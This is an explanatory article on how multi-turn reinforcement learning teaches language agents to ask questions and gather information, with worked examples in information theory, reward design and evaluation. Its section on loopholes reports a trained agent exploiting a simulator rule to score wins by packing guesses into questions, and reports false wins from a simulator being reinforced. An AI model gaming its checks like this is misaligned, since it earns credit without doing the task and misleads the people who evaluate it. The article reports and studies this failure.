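# How Language Agents Trained by Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Explore and Seek Information

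## What does it mean for a language agent to explore?

A language agent is a large language model that takes actions as well as writing text. Software around the model sends out its questions, commands and tool calls and returns the results to it as text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this software a harness. Reinforcement learning is one way to train such an agent. The agent attempts a task many times, each attempt earns a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the behaviour that earned better rewards more likely. In multi-turn reinforcement learning, an attempt consists of several actions, and the agent receives a reply after each one.

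Agents often start without the facts they need. A support assistant does not know which device the customer owns, and a coding agent does not know which file holds the bug. They have to get these facts by asking questions, trying things or running tests, and each step delays the answer. A central research question is whether rewarding only the final result teaches an agent to gather facts or to guess early. Most training experiments on this question use models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems, so it is uncertain how much of what they found applies to those larger systems.

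### One game as a decision process

The game of twenty questions illustrates most of the problem of exploration. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (Auzina, Strüber and colleagues, 2026) trained agents of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to play it. A second language model, the user simulator, is given a secret word and answers yes or no. A turn is one question or guess and its reply, and an episode is one complete game. The episode ends with a reward if the agent names the word, and with a score of zero if twenty turns pass first. The arithmetic below uses a smaller game, in which the secret is one of sixteen equally likely animals and the agent is given the list.

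Researchers usually model such tasks as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a sequence of decisions in which the agent cannot see everything that matters. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the following notation. The hidden state $s^*$ is the secret animal. At turn $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ (a question) and receives a reply $o_t$, whose probability depends on the action and the hidden state. The history $h_t$ consists of the task prompt and all earlier actions and replies. The agent's policy $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ gives the probability of each possible next action, which for a language model is the probability of writing that text after that history. At the end, a checker assigns the whole episode $\tau$ a reward $R(\tau)$.

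The history matters because of what it implies about the hidden state. An agent's belief $b_t$ is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible answers after seeing $h_t$. Bayes' rule says how a reply should change it:

$$b_{t+1}(s) \propto P(o_t \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s)$$

Suppose an agent is trying to identify one of sixteen equally likely animals, eight of which are mammals. If it asks "Is it a mammal?" and the truthful reply is "no", the probability of each mammal drops to zero and that of each remaining animal rises from 1/16 to 1/8.

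A language model does not store such a table in a form that researchers can read directly. Zou and colleagues treat belief mainly as an analyst's abstraction. Auzina and colleagues estimate one piece of it by measuring the probability that the model assigns to the true word when given a fixed prompt about the secret. *ECHO* (Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy, 2026) avoids the difficulty by using a game about a secret whole number, in which the environment can determine exactly which candidates the replies have not ruled out. However belief is measured, the idea separates the skill of choosing an informative question from the skill of using the reply. For example, an agent can ask a good question and then name an animal that the reply has just ruled out.

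### What a question is worth

Uncertainty about the answer has a standard measure, Shannon entropy, $H(b) = -\sum_s b(s)\log_2 b(s)$, in bits. Sixteen equally likely animals give 4 bits and a certain answer gives 0. The information gain of a question is the fall in entropy that its reply brings. Since the agent has to choose before it hears the reply, it needs the average over possible replies, the expected information gain:

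$$\mathrm{EIG}(q) = H(b) - \sum_o P(o \mid q)\, H(b_{q,o})$$

Here $b_{q,o}$ is the belief after asking $q$ and receiving the answer $o$. *Question Asking as Program Generation* (2017), which studies the questions people ask in the game Battleship, combined this measure with Bayes' rule. *Learning to Ask Informative Questions* (2024) applies the measure to language models playing twenty questions.

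A question that splits the sixteen animals evenly reduces the uncertainty from 4 bits to 3 whatever the reply, so it yields exactly 1 bit. "Is it the zebra?" yields about 0.34 bits on average. One time in sixteen the reply is "yes", which removes all 4 bits. Otherwise fifteen animals remain, with an entropy of about 3.91 bits, so the agent gains about 0.09 bits.

These figures assume truthful replies. *CLARINET* (2024), a system that asks clarifying questions to retrieve the right item, uses an equivalent form of the formula in which expected information gain is the uncertainty about the reply minus the part of that uncertainty due to noise. If the user simulator gives the wrong reply one time in ten, the expected gain falls from 1 bit to 0.53 for the even split and from 0.34 to 0.14 for the zebra question. A noisy simulator therefore makes all questions look less useful than they are.

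With sixteen equally likely animals, an agent that halves the list needs five turns, four to isolate the animal and one to name it. An agent that names animals one by one needs 8.5 turns on average. *Twenty Questions Games Always End With Yes* (Gill and Wu, 2010) examines why the final naming turn belongs in the count, and its result implies that good play takes at most 4.5 turns on average. An agent can save that half turn, on average, by naming one of the last two animals instead of asking a question to separate them.

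Gill and Wu also found that with four candidates, naming them one at a time never takes more turns on average than first splitting them into two pairs. When the candidates are equally likely, both methods average 2.5 turns, even though a first guess such as "Is it the zebra?" yields only 0.81 bits and the split yields 1 bit. Information gain does not account for the fact that a correct guess ends the game. It is therefore a good guide to questions early in an episode but a poorer one near the end, when a guess may be the best move even though another question would yield more information.

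### How one final score trains many turns

The simplest training signal is an outcome reward, a score given once, at the end, for whether the agent solved the task. To learn from it, the algorithm samples episodes from the current model, which practitioners call rollouts, and follows the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_\tau \Big( R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t) \Big)$$

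The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $J$ for the expected reward. Each term in the sum is the direction in which to move the weights to make one action more probable, and the reward determines how far to move them. The history includes the environment's replies, but *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the algorithm masks them and trains the model only on what the agent wrote.

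In practice, algorithms replace the raw reward with an advantage, an estimate of how much better things went than expected. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which trains a value function $V(h_t)$ to predict the reward still to come. With an outcome reward and no discounting, the simplest version of the advantage is $R(\tau) - V(h_t)$, which subtracts a separate baseline for each turn from the same final score. Other versions also use the change in $V$ from one turn to the next, so a question that raises the predicted chance of success can receive credit immediately. PPO also clips its updates, so that once an action's probability has moved by more than a set fraction, say 20 per cent, in the favoured direction, moving it further does not improve the objective.

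All this depends on a good value function. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization), gives two reasons to do without one. It is typically another model about as large as the one in training, and it is hard to make accurate at every token (a word or piece of a word) when only the last token earns a reward. GRPO samples a group of $G$ rollouts from the same prompt and compares their scores:

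$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Every token of rollout $i$ then receives the same advantage $A_i$. In a multi-turn rollout, this includes every token of every turn, as *PBSD* (2026) shows by writing out the gradient.

Suppose the secret is the zebra and the limit is five turns. One rollout opens with "is it the zebra?" and wins. Another asks four perfect halving questions, misreads the last reply and names the horse. Two more guess at random and lose. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the lucky guess gets an advantage of about +1.73 and every turn in the other three rollouts gets about −0.58. Training therefore discourages the four good questions as much as the random guesses. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment (working out which turns deserve credit or blame), describes the same effect at larger scale,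 where one wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

Outcome reward is still useful because the luck evens out over many secrets. Opening with the zebra wins one game in sixteen, while halving wins whenever the agent reads the replies correctly. The policy gradient is therefore correct on average, but noisy. Nath and colleagues proved that if turns of different worth can produce equal total rewards, no estimate based only on a single episode's total can recover the worth of each turn. How much this matters in practice depends on how many rollouts one can run and how long the episodes are.

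Another weakness of GRPO is that a group's scores provide no training signal when all its rollouts succeed or all fail, because every advantage is then zero (*Rewarding the Unlikely*, 2025).

### Turn penalties, discounting and turn-level rewards

Designers can change what the agent learns by changing the reward. A turn penalty subtracts a fixed amount for every turn used. *LMRL Gym* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2023), an early set of multi-turn training tasks, scores twenty questions by penalty alone, giving 0 for the turn that names the object and −1 for any other. Discounting multiplies a reward by a factor $\gamma$ below 1 for each turn it is delayed. Many language-agent experiments leave discounting out; *EPO* (2025), for example, sets $\gamma = 1$, so a late success is worth as much as an early one. Penalties and discounting differ when the agent fails. A score of zero stays zero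 when discounted, but turn penalties keep adding up, so an agent that is unlikely to succeed scores better by giving up quickly if the rules allow it.

A turn-level reward scores a single turn, for instance for how much its reply revealed. Auzina and colleagues combine all three kinds of payment in one formula:

$$r_t = r_{\text{outcome}} + \lambda \max(\Delta_t, 0) + r_{\text{penalty}}$$

The term $\Delta_t$ is the increase in the log-probability that the model assigns to the true answer after turn $t$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The penalty covers the number of turns, repeated questions and bad formatting. The paper's version of GRPO compares each turn with the same-numbered turn in the other rollouts, so it credits the reward for a revealing question to that question.

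With the sixteen animals one can work out which style of play each scheme favours.

| How the episode is scored | Four halvings, then the name | Animals named one by one (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward of 1, limit of 20 turns | 1 | 1 |
| Outcome reward of 1, limit of 5 turns | 1 | 0.31 |
| −1 for each turn that does not name the animal | −4 | −7.5 |
| Outcome reward of 1, discounted by 0.9 per turn | 0.66 | 0.51 |
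| Information gain summed over the episode | 4 bits | 4 bits |

With twenty turns available, both agents earn the full outcome reward, because sixteen guesses always suffice. With a limit of five turns, the same reward favours halving by three to one. Whether outcome reward calls for exploration therefore depends partly on the task and its turn limit, and a result from one game does not establish a general rule about the reward. With twenty turns, total information gain is also the same for both agents, since each starts with 4 bits of uncertainty and finishes with none. Rewarding information gain at each turn separates them only if training credits each turn with its own gain or penalises each turn used.

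### Two meanings of "exploration"

Training-time exploration is variety in the behaviour used for training. Schulman and colleagues mean this when they suggest a bonus for randomness "to ensure sufficient exploration". In language models, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), it comes mainly from random sampling of the next token, which designers adjust through the sampling temperature and through bonuses that keep the model's choices spread out.

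*Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses "exploration" differently, to mean probing an unfamiliar environment to find out what is in it and how it works. This is within-episode exploration, where an agent acts to learn about the task at hand, and it is the sense that matters for whether an agent gathers facts or guesses. The paper limits the term to probing without an assigned goal, but a question asked in pursuit of a goal also counts.

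An agent can vary its behavior between rollouts without exploring well within a game, and it can explore well without varying. A fixed script that always asks the same four halving questions explores each game perfectly, though every rollout uses the same questions. An agent that names a random animal every turn varies a great deal but learns little in each game. The two are connected through training, because the algorithm can't reinforce halving questions if no rollout ever contains one.

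*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) separates breadth from depth using Pass@(K,T), the chance that at least one of K independent attempts succeeds when each may last at most T turns. An agent that makes sixteen attempts of one random guess each has a 64 per cent chance of finding the animal, while an agent that halves the remaining candidates with each question always finds it in a single attempt of five turns. The separate attempts cannot build on one another, although some training methods, such as the one in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025), let an agent carry lessons from one episode into the next.

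### When an early answer is premature

Ye and colleagues use the term premature exploitation for an agent acting on prior knowledge before it has enough information about its surroundings. This definition doesn't specify how much information is enough. A usable definition has to account for limits on how much the agent can ask or test. Premature commitment is settling on an answer or option when another question or test within those limits would have raised the expected result. The definition includes options to cover tasks such as bandit problems, in which the agent chooses repeatedly among alternatives with unknown payoffs.

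Suppose an agent must give one final answer, as it might when making a diagnosis. Four candidates are equally likely, a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and each question asked beforehand subtracts $c$. Answering immediately earns 0.25 on average. Asking one question that halves the candidates makes the expected reward $0.5 - c$, and asking two makes it $1 - 2c$. If $c$ is 0.1, the agent should ask both questions, and an immediate answer is premature. If $c$ is 0.4, answering immediately is best, though the answer will be wrong three times in four. If $c$ is 0.3, one question lowers the expected reward to 0.2, but two raise it to 0.4. An agent that looks only one question ahead will then stop too soon, so a test for premature answers has to count what a question makes possible later.

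The probabilities in this calculation should be those the evidence supports. An agent that is 95 per cent sure of the zebra when the replies justify only 25 per cent commits prematurely, even though stopping is sensible given its own estimate.

Prior knowledge can also make an early answer reasonable. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that on MediQ, a test in which the agent questions a simulated patient, a 30-billion-parameter model answered 60 to 70 per cent of cases correctly from the incomplete opening information. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether a model asked the right questions. The paper instead measures final sufficiency, which is whether the facts obtained by the end determine a single answer. This standard is stricter than the cost-based one, because an agent that stops at 95 per cent certainty fails it even when another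 question would have a high cost.

A short episode doesn't prove that the agent rushed, either. In one of their examples, four swimming animals remain: shark, dolphin, penguin and turtle. If the agent asks whether the animal has gills and the answer is yes, it can name the shark after one question. If the secret animal is the turtle, the agent needs to ask about gills, eggs and feathers to be sure, because each answer rules out only one of the other three animals.

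## How can one tell whether an agent is really gathering information?

A rising success rate does not show how an agent solves its tasks. The agent may have already known the answer, guessed it or found a gap in the rules. Prior knowledge accounts for much of the score on MediQ, where a 30-billion-parameter model was often right without asking the patient anything. When Huang and colleagues gave the same model the complete record, its accuracy rose by only 22 to 28 points, to between 86 and 91 per cent. That gain is the most that good questions could add, and an agent that scores 65 per cent may have learned nothing from the patient.

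Luck matters most when there are few possible answers. In Murder Mystery, a detective game that Auzina and colleagues used as a test, each case has at most five suspects. An agent that names one of five at random has an 83 per cent chance of being right at least once in eight attempts. The simulator's instructions also let the detective carry on after a wrong accusation, so an agent could win within a single episode by accusing each suspect in turn.

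### Three tests

Three tests help to separate information gathering from these other routes to success.

The informativeness test compares an agent's questions before and after training. If training taught the agent to gather information, its questions should remove more uncertainty than the ones it used to ask at the same stage of a game. The stage matters because models tend to learn less per question once few candidates remain.

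The reply test keeps the questions fixed and changes the replies. An agent that relies on the replies should change its answer when they support a different one, and its accuracy should fall when the experimenter removes them. Huang and colleagues built a version of this test into their tasks, which they group into families that start from the same information and differ only in the hidden answer. A model that ignores the replies can therefore do no better than chance.

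The transfer test gives the agent a task it did not train on, or more turns than it had in training. An agent that has memorised a word list or learned the quirks of one simulator should lose its advantage there. Memorisation is a practical worry because, according to Auzina and colleagues, the only two earlier studies that trained agents on fresh games of twenty questions used 157 words and set none aside for testing. Their own tests use separate words, other games and episodes of up to 50 turns, compared with 20 in training.

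An agent can pass one test and fail another. For example, an agent that asks good questions but ignores the replies passes the informativeness test but fails the reply test. A failed transfer test is the hardest result to interpret, because the model may lack knowledge that the new task requires.

### The guessing games

Most experiments use guessing games, because the experimenter knows the hidden answer and can check the agent's progress towards it. Later experiments followed the example of LMRL-Gym, a set of eight tasks that Abdulhai and colleagues released in 2023. Five are text versions of games and puzzles such as chess, Wordle and mazes. The other three are conversations: twenty questions, a negotiation over a car, and Guess My City, in which the agent can ask yes-or-no questions as well as open ones, for example about the local food.

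To build the two guessing games cheaply, the researchers used GPT-3.5 to write 1,000 conversations for each, trained small GPT-2 models on them to play both parts, and used those models to generate 100,000 more. The agents were also GPT-2 models, with at most 1.5 billion parameters. On a scale where 50 is the average score of the training conversations and 100 is the best possible score, an agent trained to imitate the conversations scored 57 in twenty questions and 30 in Guess My City. The best reinforcement learning method scored 87 and 88, while PPO scored 73 and 50.

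GPT-4, given a few examples and no training, beat them all with scores of 96 and 92. The researchers thought this was probably because the simulators had learned from GPT-3.5's conversations. They offered the benchmark as a way to compare algorithms, not as a measure of how well a model talks to people. Its scores measure only reward, so we can't tell from them whether a trained agent asked better questions or had learned which objects and cities come up most often.

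Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues assembled ten kinds of task for PAPRIKA, a method that trains a model to prefer its own more successful episodes (*Training a Generally Curious Agent*, 2025). Language models simulate the environment in twenty questions, Guess My City, customer service and Murder Mystery. Ordinary programs run the other six, including Wordle, Battleship, Minesweeper and a bandit problem in which the agent presses buttons with unknown payoffs for 20 turns and then names the best one.

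Another of the six is Mastermind, where the agent has 12 turns to find a four-digit code. If the code is 1706 and the agent tries 1608, the program reports two digits in the right place and one in the wrong place. These replies are always correct, and an experimenter can work out exactly which of the 10,000 codes are still possible after each one. Simulated conversations resemble real use more closely, but they offer neither of these advantages.

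### What each measure leaves out

Information gain per turn is the most direct measure for the informativeness test. Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, treat all remaining candidates as equally likely, so a reply that cuts the list from $N$ candidates to $N'$ yields

$$\mathrm{IG} = \log_2 N - \log_2 N'$$

This measure counts the gain from the reply the agent actually received, not the expected gain, so a lucky guess scores very well. An agent that names the right city out of 40 on its first turn gains 5.3 bits, although the expected gain from that guess was small. Averaging over many games reduces this problem, but it doesn't show whether the agent used the information it received.

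Some researchers count the candidates eliminated instead, which gives early questions higher scores than late ones. A question that halves sixteen animals removes eight and one that halves the last two removes one, though each yields 1 bit. Huang and colleagues divide a question's expected information gain by the uncertainty before the question, which gives late questions higher scores. The question that separates the last two animals scores 1, and the one that halves sixteen scores 0.25. When people compared 200 pairs of questions without seeing the scores, they agreed with this measure 76.5 per cent of the time.

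Repeated questions are easy to count and usually wasted, but a new question can be just as useless. Auzina and colleagues print one customer-service game in which the agent had to find out why a car was vibrating. It spent nearly all of its 20 turns guessing the make and model, and never asked about the vibration. A fall in repeats is also weak evidence of better information gathering when the reward penalises them, as it did in that paper's training.

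An agent may use fewer turns because it asks better questions or because it guesses sooner, so the number of turns needs to be read alongside accuracy. If failed games are counted as using the full turn limit, as they are in Pedrozo and colleagues' study, the average number of turns also partly reflects the success rate.

Pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once in $k$ attempts, can show whether training lets an agent solve tasks it never solved before. But the score also rises when an agent varies its guesses, especially when there are few possible answers, so Auzina and colleagues treat the single-attempt score as the better guide in Murder Mystery.

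### How models do without special training

Three studies from 2026 show how well language models gather information without being trained for it. Pedrozo and colleagues compared models that do and do not write out their reasoning before each question. The agent could ask up to 30 yes-or-no questions to identify a hidden city from the world's 40 most populous. One copy of an 8-billion-parameter model answered the questions, and another removed the cities that each answer ruled out. Each agent played 120 games seeing the current list of cities and 120 seeing only the conversation. The comparison also included a Llama model trained with PAPRIKA.

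| Agent | Won, list hidden | Turns | Bits per turn | Won, list shown | Turns | Bits per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 18.7 | 0.35 | 100% | 9.3 | 0.64 |
| The same, trained with PAPRIKA | 78% | 17.2 | 0.40 | 100% | 9.6 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning off | 8% | 29.6 | 0.17 | 77% | 16.0 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning on | 94% | 15.8 | 0.41 | 100% | 8.9 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct (no reasoning) | 10% | 29.1 | 0.14 | 100% | 8.0 | 0.70 |
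| Qwen3 30B Thinking (reasoning) | 93% | 14.9 | 0.42 | 100% | 7.1 | 0.78 |

Qwen3 8B offers the cleanest comparison because the same model played with reasoning on and off. Reasoning raised its win rate with a hidden list from 8 to 94 per cent and more than doubled the information it gained per turn. The two 30-billion-parameter agents are separately trained models, so reasoning is not the only difference between them. Reasoning isn't essential to winning, since Llama won 81 per cent of its games without it. The differences between the two Llama models are small and could be due to chance.

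Without reasoning and without the list, Qwen3 8B gathered 4.95 of the 5.32 bits needed to identify a city, which on average left only one or two candidates. Yet it won only 8 per cent of its games, so its win rate is a poor measure of how much information its questions gathered. The prompt may have contributed to the low win rate, because it told agents to avoid questions that reveal the target, and some models may have taken this as a reason not to name a city.

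Pedrozo and colleagues also extracted the questions that the reasoning models considered before choosing one. With the list hidden, the 8-billion-parameter model considered about ten questions per turn and picked the most informative one 19 per cent of the time. This figure probably understates the model's judgement, because the researchers scored each question by the reply it would have received, which the model could not know. With the list shown, the best question considered gained 1.1 to 1.4 bits on average. A yes-or-no question can be expected to yield at most 1 bit, so some of the "best" questions scored well only because they happened to get an unlikely reply.

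Huang and colleagues tested whether models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, know what to ask and when to stop. They used 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. In every domain except general knowledge, the researchers know how many facts a problem lacks and which ones would settle it. On the logic problems, models almost always recognised that something was missing, but they underestimated how much. When two facts were missing, their guesses were too low more than four times as often as too high. No model picked the right facts in more than 40 per cent of the problems missing two, or in more than 20 per cent of those missing three.

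In the conversations that followed, models often stopped before they had enough information, although there was no penalty for asking questions and they had up to ten turns. They solved the logic problems when the researchers supplied all the missing facts, so their weakness on those problems was in gathering information. A poor first question did little harm. For 12 of 14 models, conversations that reached a relevant fact only on the second question ended with sufficient information nearly as often, within 5 percentage points, as those that reached one on the first. On the hardest logic problems, models that asked more questions also tended to do better, though they may have done so because they were more capable in general.

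To test how well models use replies, Huang and colleagues gave several of them the same transcript of a finished game of twenty questions and asked each to name the answer. Stronger models were right more often.

In both of these studies, the hidden answer comes from a fairly small set, which makes it easier to find. *RE-SEARCH* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent no such set. The agent reads the research problem of a published machine-learning paper and has 100 yes-or-no questions to work out the paper's central idea. Another model answers from the full text. After every ten questions, the agent writes its best guess, and three model judges score it from 1 to 10. The game uses 200 papers that became public after the training cutoffs of the six tested models.

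Every model improved most over the first ten questions, by 1.3 to 3.2 points. The next twenty added only 0.2 to 0.8 points. Over the remaining seventy, three models gained almost nothing, two improved slowly, and only GPT-5.4 kept improving steadily. An agent can therefore keep asking new questions for most of an episode without getting closer to the answer.

The early questions also had lasting effects. For each of four models, Gao and colleagues took the best and worst games on each paper, cut them off after 30 questions and had the same model finish each one three more times. The better start still led at question 100 on 73 to 79 per cent of papers.

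To find out why models stalled, the researchers had four models each propose a question every turn and let one of the four choose which to ask. The three weaker models scored more than a point higher after 30 questions when choosing from this pool than when working alone, whereas choosing at random from the same pool did not improve scores significantly. Gao and colleagues conclude that weak models can recognise a good question but often cannot produce one. Models also choose imperfectly, since GPT-5.4 scored 0.59 points lower with the shared pool than with only its own questions.

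In the game records, models stalled in two ways. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 started only about five lines of inquiry per game and listed variants within them, while GPT-OSS-120B started almost fourteen and often abandoned a line after a "yes" answer. Scores were highest at about eight lines per game. This is a correlation across 1,200 games, so it does not establish that making a model follow eight lines would improve its score.

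### Unreliable simulators and hidden lists

All these measures rely on the replies being right. In the car game, the simulated customer said the car was a Honda, then a Toyota Corolla, then a Honda again, then a Toyota Camry. The agent was asking about the wrong thing, but no agent could have made sense of those replies, whatever it asked. In two games where the secret word was "honeycrisp", the simulator said "yes" when one agent asked whether the word was a kind of red apple and "no" when another asked almost the same question.

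Simulators vary widely in accuracy, which researchers can measure against human labels. Gao and colleagues compared three candidate models with human labels on 795 answers and found agreement of 94, 86 and 78 per cent. They used the best of the three, which confused "yes" and "no" in only 1.1 per cent of cases. Researchers can also test an agent with a different simulator after training. Auzina and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter agent won 36 per cent of games with its training simulator and 31 and 38 per cent with two much larger ones, so it had not merely adapted to how one model answers.

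Some experiments cause a different problem by giving the agent the list of candidates, as the prompts in *Game of Thought* (2026) do. One of those prompts also tells the agent to split the items into almost equal groups, so an even split shows that the agent can follow instructions but is weak evidence that it would have chosen that strategy itself. A prompt in *Value of Information* (2026) lists the possible animals, forbids repeated questions and early guesses, and tells the agent to use all 20 questions, so we can't learn much about the agent's strategy from how often it repeats questions or how many turns it uses.

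Information gain can be low for a sensible question when only the experimenter has the list of candidates. "Does the city have more than a million people?" is useful to an agent that is considering every city in the world. But if the list contains only the 40 largest cities, the question has zero information gain because the answer is "yes" for all of them. A low score in a hidden-list game can therefore result from either poor questions or a mismatch between the agent's candidates and the experimenter's.

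### Two loopholes

Auzina and colleagues' training game contained a loophole that their agent learned to use. The model that answered the questions also decided when the game was over, and its instructions were to reply "Finished" whenever a question mentioned the secret word, whether or not the agent was making a guess. The model was supposed to reject a turn that contained several questions, but it could accept one question with a list of examples, so the agent could end the game by including the secret word in the list.

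The agent learned to name a broad category and list its best-known members, for example by asking whether the word is a vegetable "such as, carrot, onion or potato". If the secret is one of the three, the agent wins at once. Otherwise, "yes" means the secret is a less familiar vegetable, and "no" rules out the whole category. One turn thus combines a category question with three guesses. The researchers describe this in an appendix as the optimal policy for the environment they had built.

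The informativeness test would not detect this trick, because the questions are more informative under those rules. With sixteen equally likely animals, eight of them mammals, the plain question "Is it a mammal?" yields 1 bit. "Is it a mammal, such as a zebra, horse or lion?" has three possible replies and yields about 1.48 bits, with a 19 per cent chance of winning immediately. If a person answered only "yes" or "no", the longer question would yield no more information than the plain one.

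One of the honeycrisp games shows how much the rule can help a weak player. The 4-billion-parameter agent learned from a reply that the fruit was an apple, a pear or an orange, but then asked about bananas, grapes, peaches, pineapples and cherries. It won by asking whether the fruit was "a honeycrisp apple, or a McIntosh apple, or a cider apple", and the success rate counts this as a full win.

The loophole also complicates comparisons with other models. The trained agents beat much larger models that had not been trained under this rule, but some of that lead may come from having learned to exploit the loophole. Testing with a different simulator does not solve this if the new one follows the same instructions. Transfer to a stricter game is better evidence that an agent is gathering information. For Guess My City, Auzina and colleagues added automatic checks that the agent names the exact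 city, asks one question per turn and proposes only one city at a time. Under those checks, the 4-billion-parameter agent still beat a version trained without turn-level rewards by 12.6 percentage points.

Tajwar and colleagues describe a different failure, which they call environment hacking. Their simulator, GPT-4o-mini, sometimes declared a win when the agent had not found the answer, and it also gave answers away. In one game of Guess My City, the agent wrongly guessed Santiago de Cuba, and the simulator replied that the city was Camaguey, despite an explicit instruction never to reveal it. The agent repeated the name, and the episode counted as a success. The agent did nothing clever to get this win, but PAPRIKA trains on successful episodes, so the agent learns to imitate false wins too.

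The researchers added two filters. In twenty questions, a program accepted only "yes", "no" or the phrase that announces a win, and discarded the episode if the simulator gave none of these in five tries. In all four simulated games, a separate GPT-4o-mini conversation checked every turn for false wins, but it missed the Camaguey error. The researchers read 200 randomly chosen successes that had passed the filters and found that three, or 1.5 per cent, were false. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4 per cent.

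The filters detect only false wins, so they do not recover games that the simulator wrongly marked as lost. For example, GPT-4o-mini often treated Kiev and Kyiv as different cities, so it could mark an agent's correct answer wrong. Tajwar and colleagues never saw the larger GPT-4o make that mistake or reveal an answer, but they could not afford to use it throughout.

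## What do agents learn when only the final result is rewarded?

An outcome reward can teach an agent to gather information, even though the reward does not depend on how the agent gets it. If a task is hard to solve without more information, episodes in which the agent collects that information succeed more often, and training makes the behaviour in those episodes more likely. The designer therefore does not need to know which questions are good. PAPRIKA provides the broadest evidence that this can work.

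### Learning from fast successes

Tajwar and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, attempt training tasks from all ten groups. Besides the games already described, these include cellular automata, in which the agent must infer the rule that turns one binary string into another. The model made 20 attempts at each task, except in Mastermind, where it made 100 attempts at each code because it rarely succeeded.

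Repeated attempts are only useful if they differ, so the researchers sampled at a high temperature, which makes the model choose improbable tokens more often. To keep the text coherent, they excluded any token less than 30% as probable as the most likely one.

Training had two stages. In the first, the model learned to imitate 17,181 of its own successful episodes. In the second, it learned from 5,260 pairs of episodes, each pair from the same task. The preferred episode was the one that succeeded in the fewest turns. The researchers drew the other at random from those that had failed or taken substantially longer. They then applied a multi-turn version of direct preference optimization (DPO), whose loss for one pair is

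$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^w \mid h_t^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^w \mid h_t^w)} - \beta \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^l \mid h_t^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^l \mid h_t^l)}\right)$$

Here $w$ marks the preferred episode and $l$ the other one, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the initial model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls when the model makes the preferred episode's actions more probable than the frozen copy does, or the other episode's actions less probable. The sums exclude the environment's replies. As under GRPO, every turn of an episode gets the same weight, so any wasted questions in a fast success are reinforced too.

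The loss depends only on the difference between the two sums, so it can also fall while both episodes become less probable. Tajwar and colleagues therefore added the imitation loss on the preferred episode in this stage too.

Training on these roughly 22,500 items raised the average success rate across the ten groups by 47 per cent relative to its starting level. The trained model also needed fewer turns, and its scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following hardly changed. The same model got worse at the tasks when it was trained instead on 100,000 ordinary conversations between people and GPT-4, so practice at long conversations does not explain the gain.

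In the 20-turn bandit task, the best button gives a reward at least 60 per cent of the time and the others at most 40 per cent, so a sensible agent tries them all and then concentrates on the promising ones. After training only on the other groups, the model chose correctly 62.25 per cent of the time, up from 42.25 per cent.

Tajwar and colleagues repeated this leave-one-out test with other groups. Success rose in every group they reported, but only minimally on Mastermind. On a different bandit test, however, which measures how much reward the agent loses while still learning, the trained model's advantage over the starting model vanished as the number of buttons grew. And in Pedrozo and colleagues' city game, the PAPRIKA model did no better than the Llama model it came from.

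PAPRIKA collected all its episodes from the starting model before training, so the model could not build on anything it discovered during training. This means PAPRIKA is not a pure test of online outcome reward. Tajwar and colleagues collected the episodes only once because it needs less computing, and they expect online reinforcement learning to work better.

Training on these pairs also rewards speed, since a quick success can be preferred to a slow one. Choosing the fastest of 20 attempts can favour lucky guesses too. If all 20 attempts at the sixteen-animal game open by naming an animal at random, there is a 72 per cent chance that at least one is right immediately and becomes the preferred episode. PAPRIKA's twenty-questions topics are far more varied, so such luck is rarer there.

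### The Echo Trap

In online training the model produces its own training episodes, so if its behaviour narrows, the data narrow too. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) studied this with StarPO, a framework that applies PPO or GRPO to whole multi-turn episodes. The reward is the total for the episode, minus 0.1 for badly formatted output, so it is nearly an outcome reward.

The agents that played three small games had only 0.5 billion parameters. One game was a single choice between two options with uncertain payoffs. Another was Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which a bad push can be impossible to undo. The third was Frozen Lake, in which the agent crosses a slippery grid and may not move in the direction it chose. A 3-billion-parameter agent shopped on WebShop, a simulated online store.

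In the small games, agents typically improved for a while and then collapsed. In the two-option game, their reasoning about the options varied early in training, but later they repeated the same phrases. Wang and colleagues call this the Echo Trap and suspect that training amplifies shortcuts the model already had. WebShop training did not collapse, probably because the model started with useful knowledge of the task and earned high rewards from the beginning.

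The spread of rewards among rollouts from the same starting point often shrank before performance fell. In Frozen Lake under PPO, the spread dropped sharply around step 40, but the average reward didn't collapse until around step 90. In Sokoban, both fell near step 10, so the shrinking spread gave no early warning.

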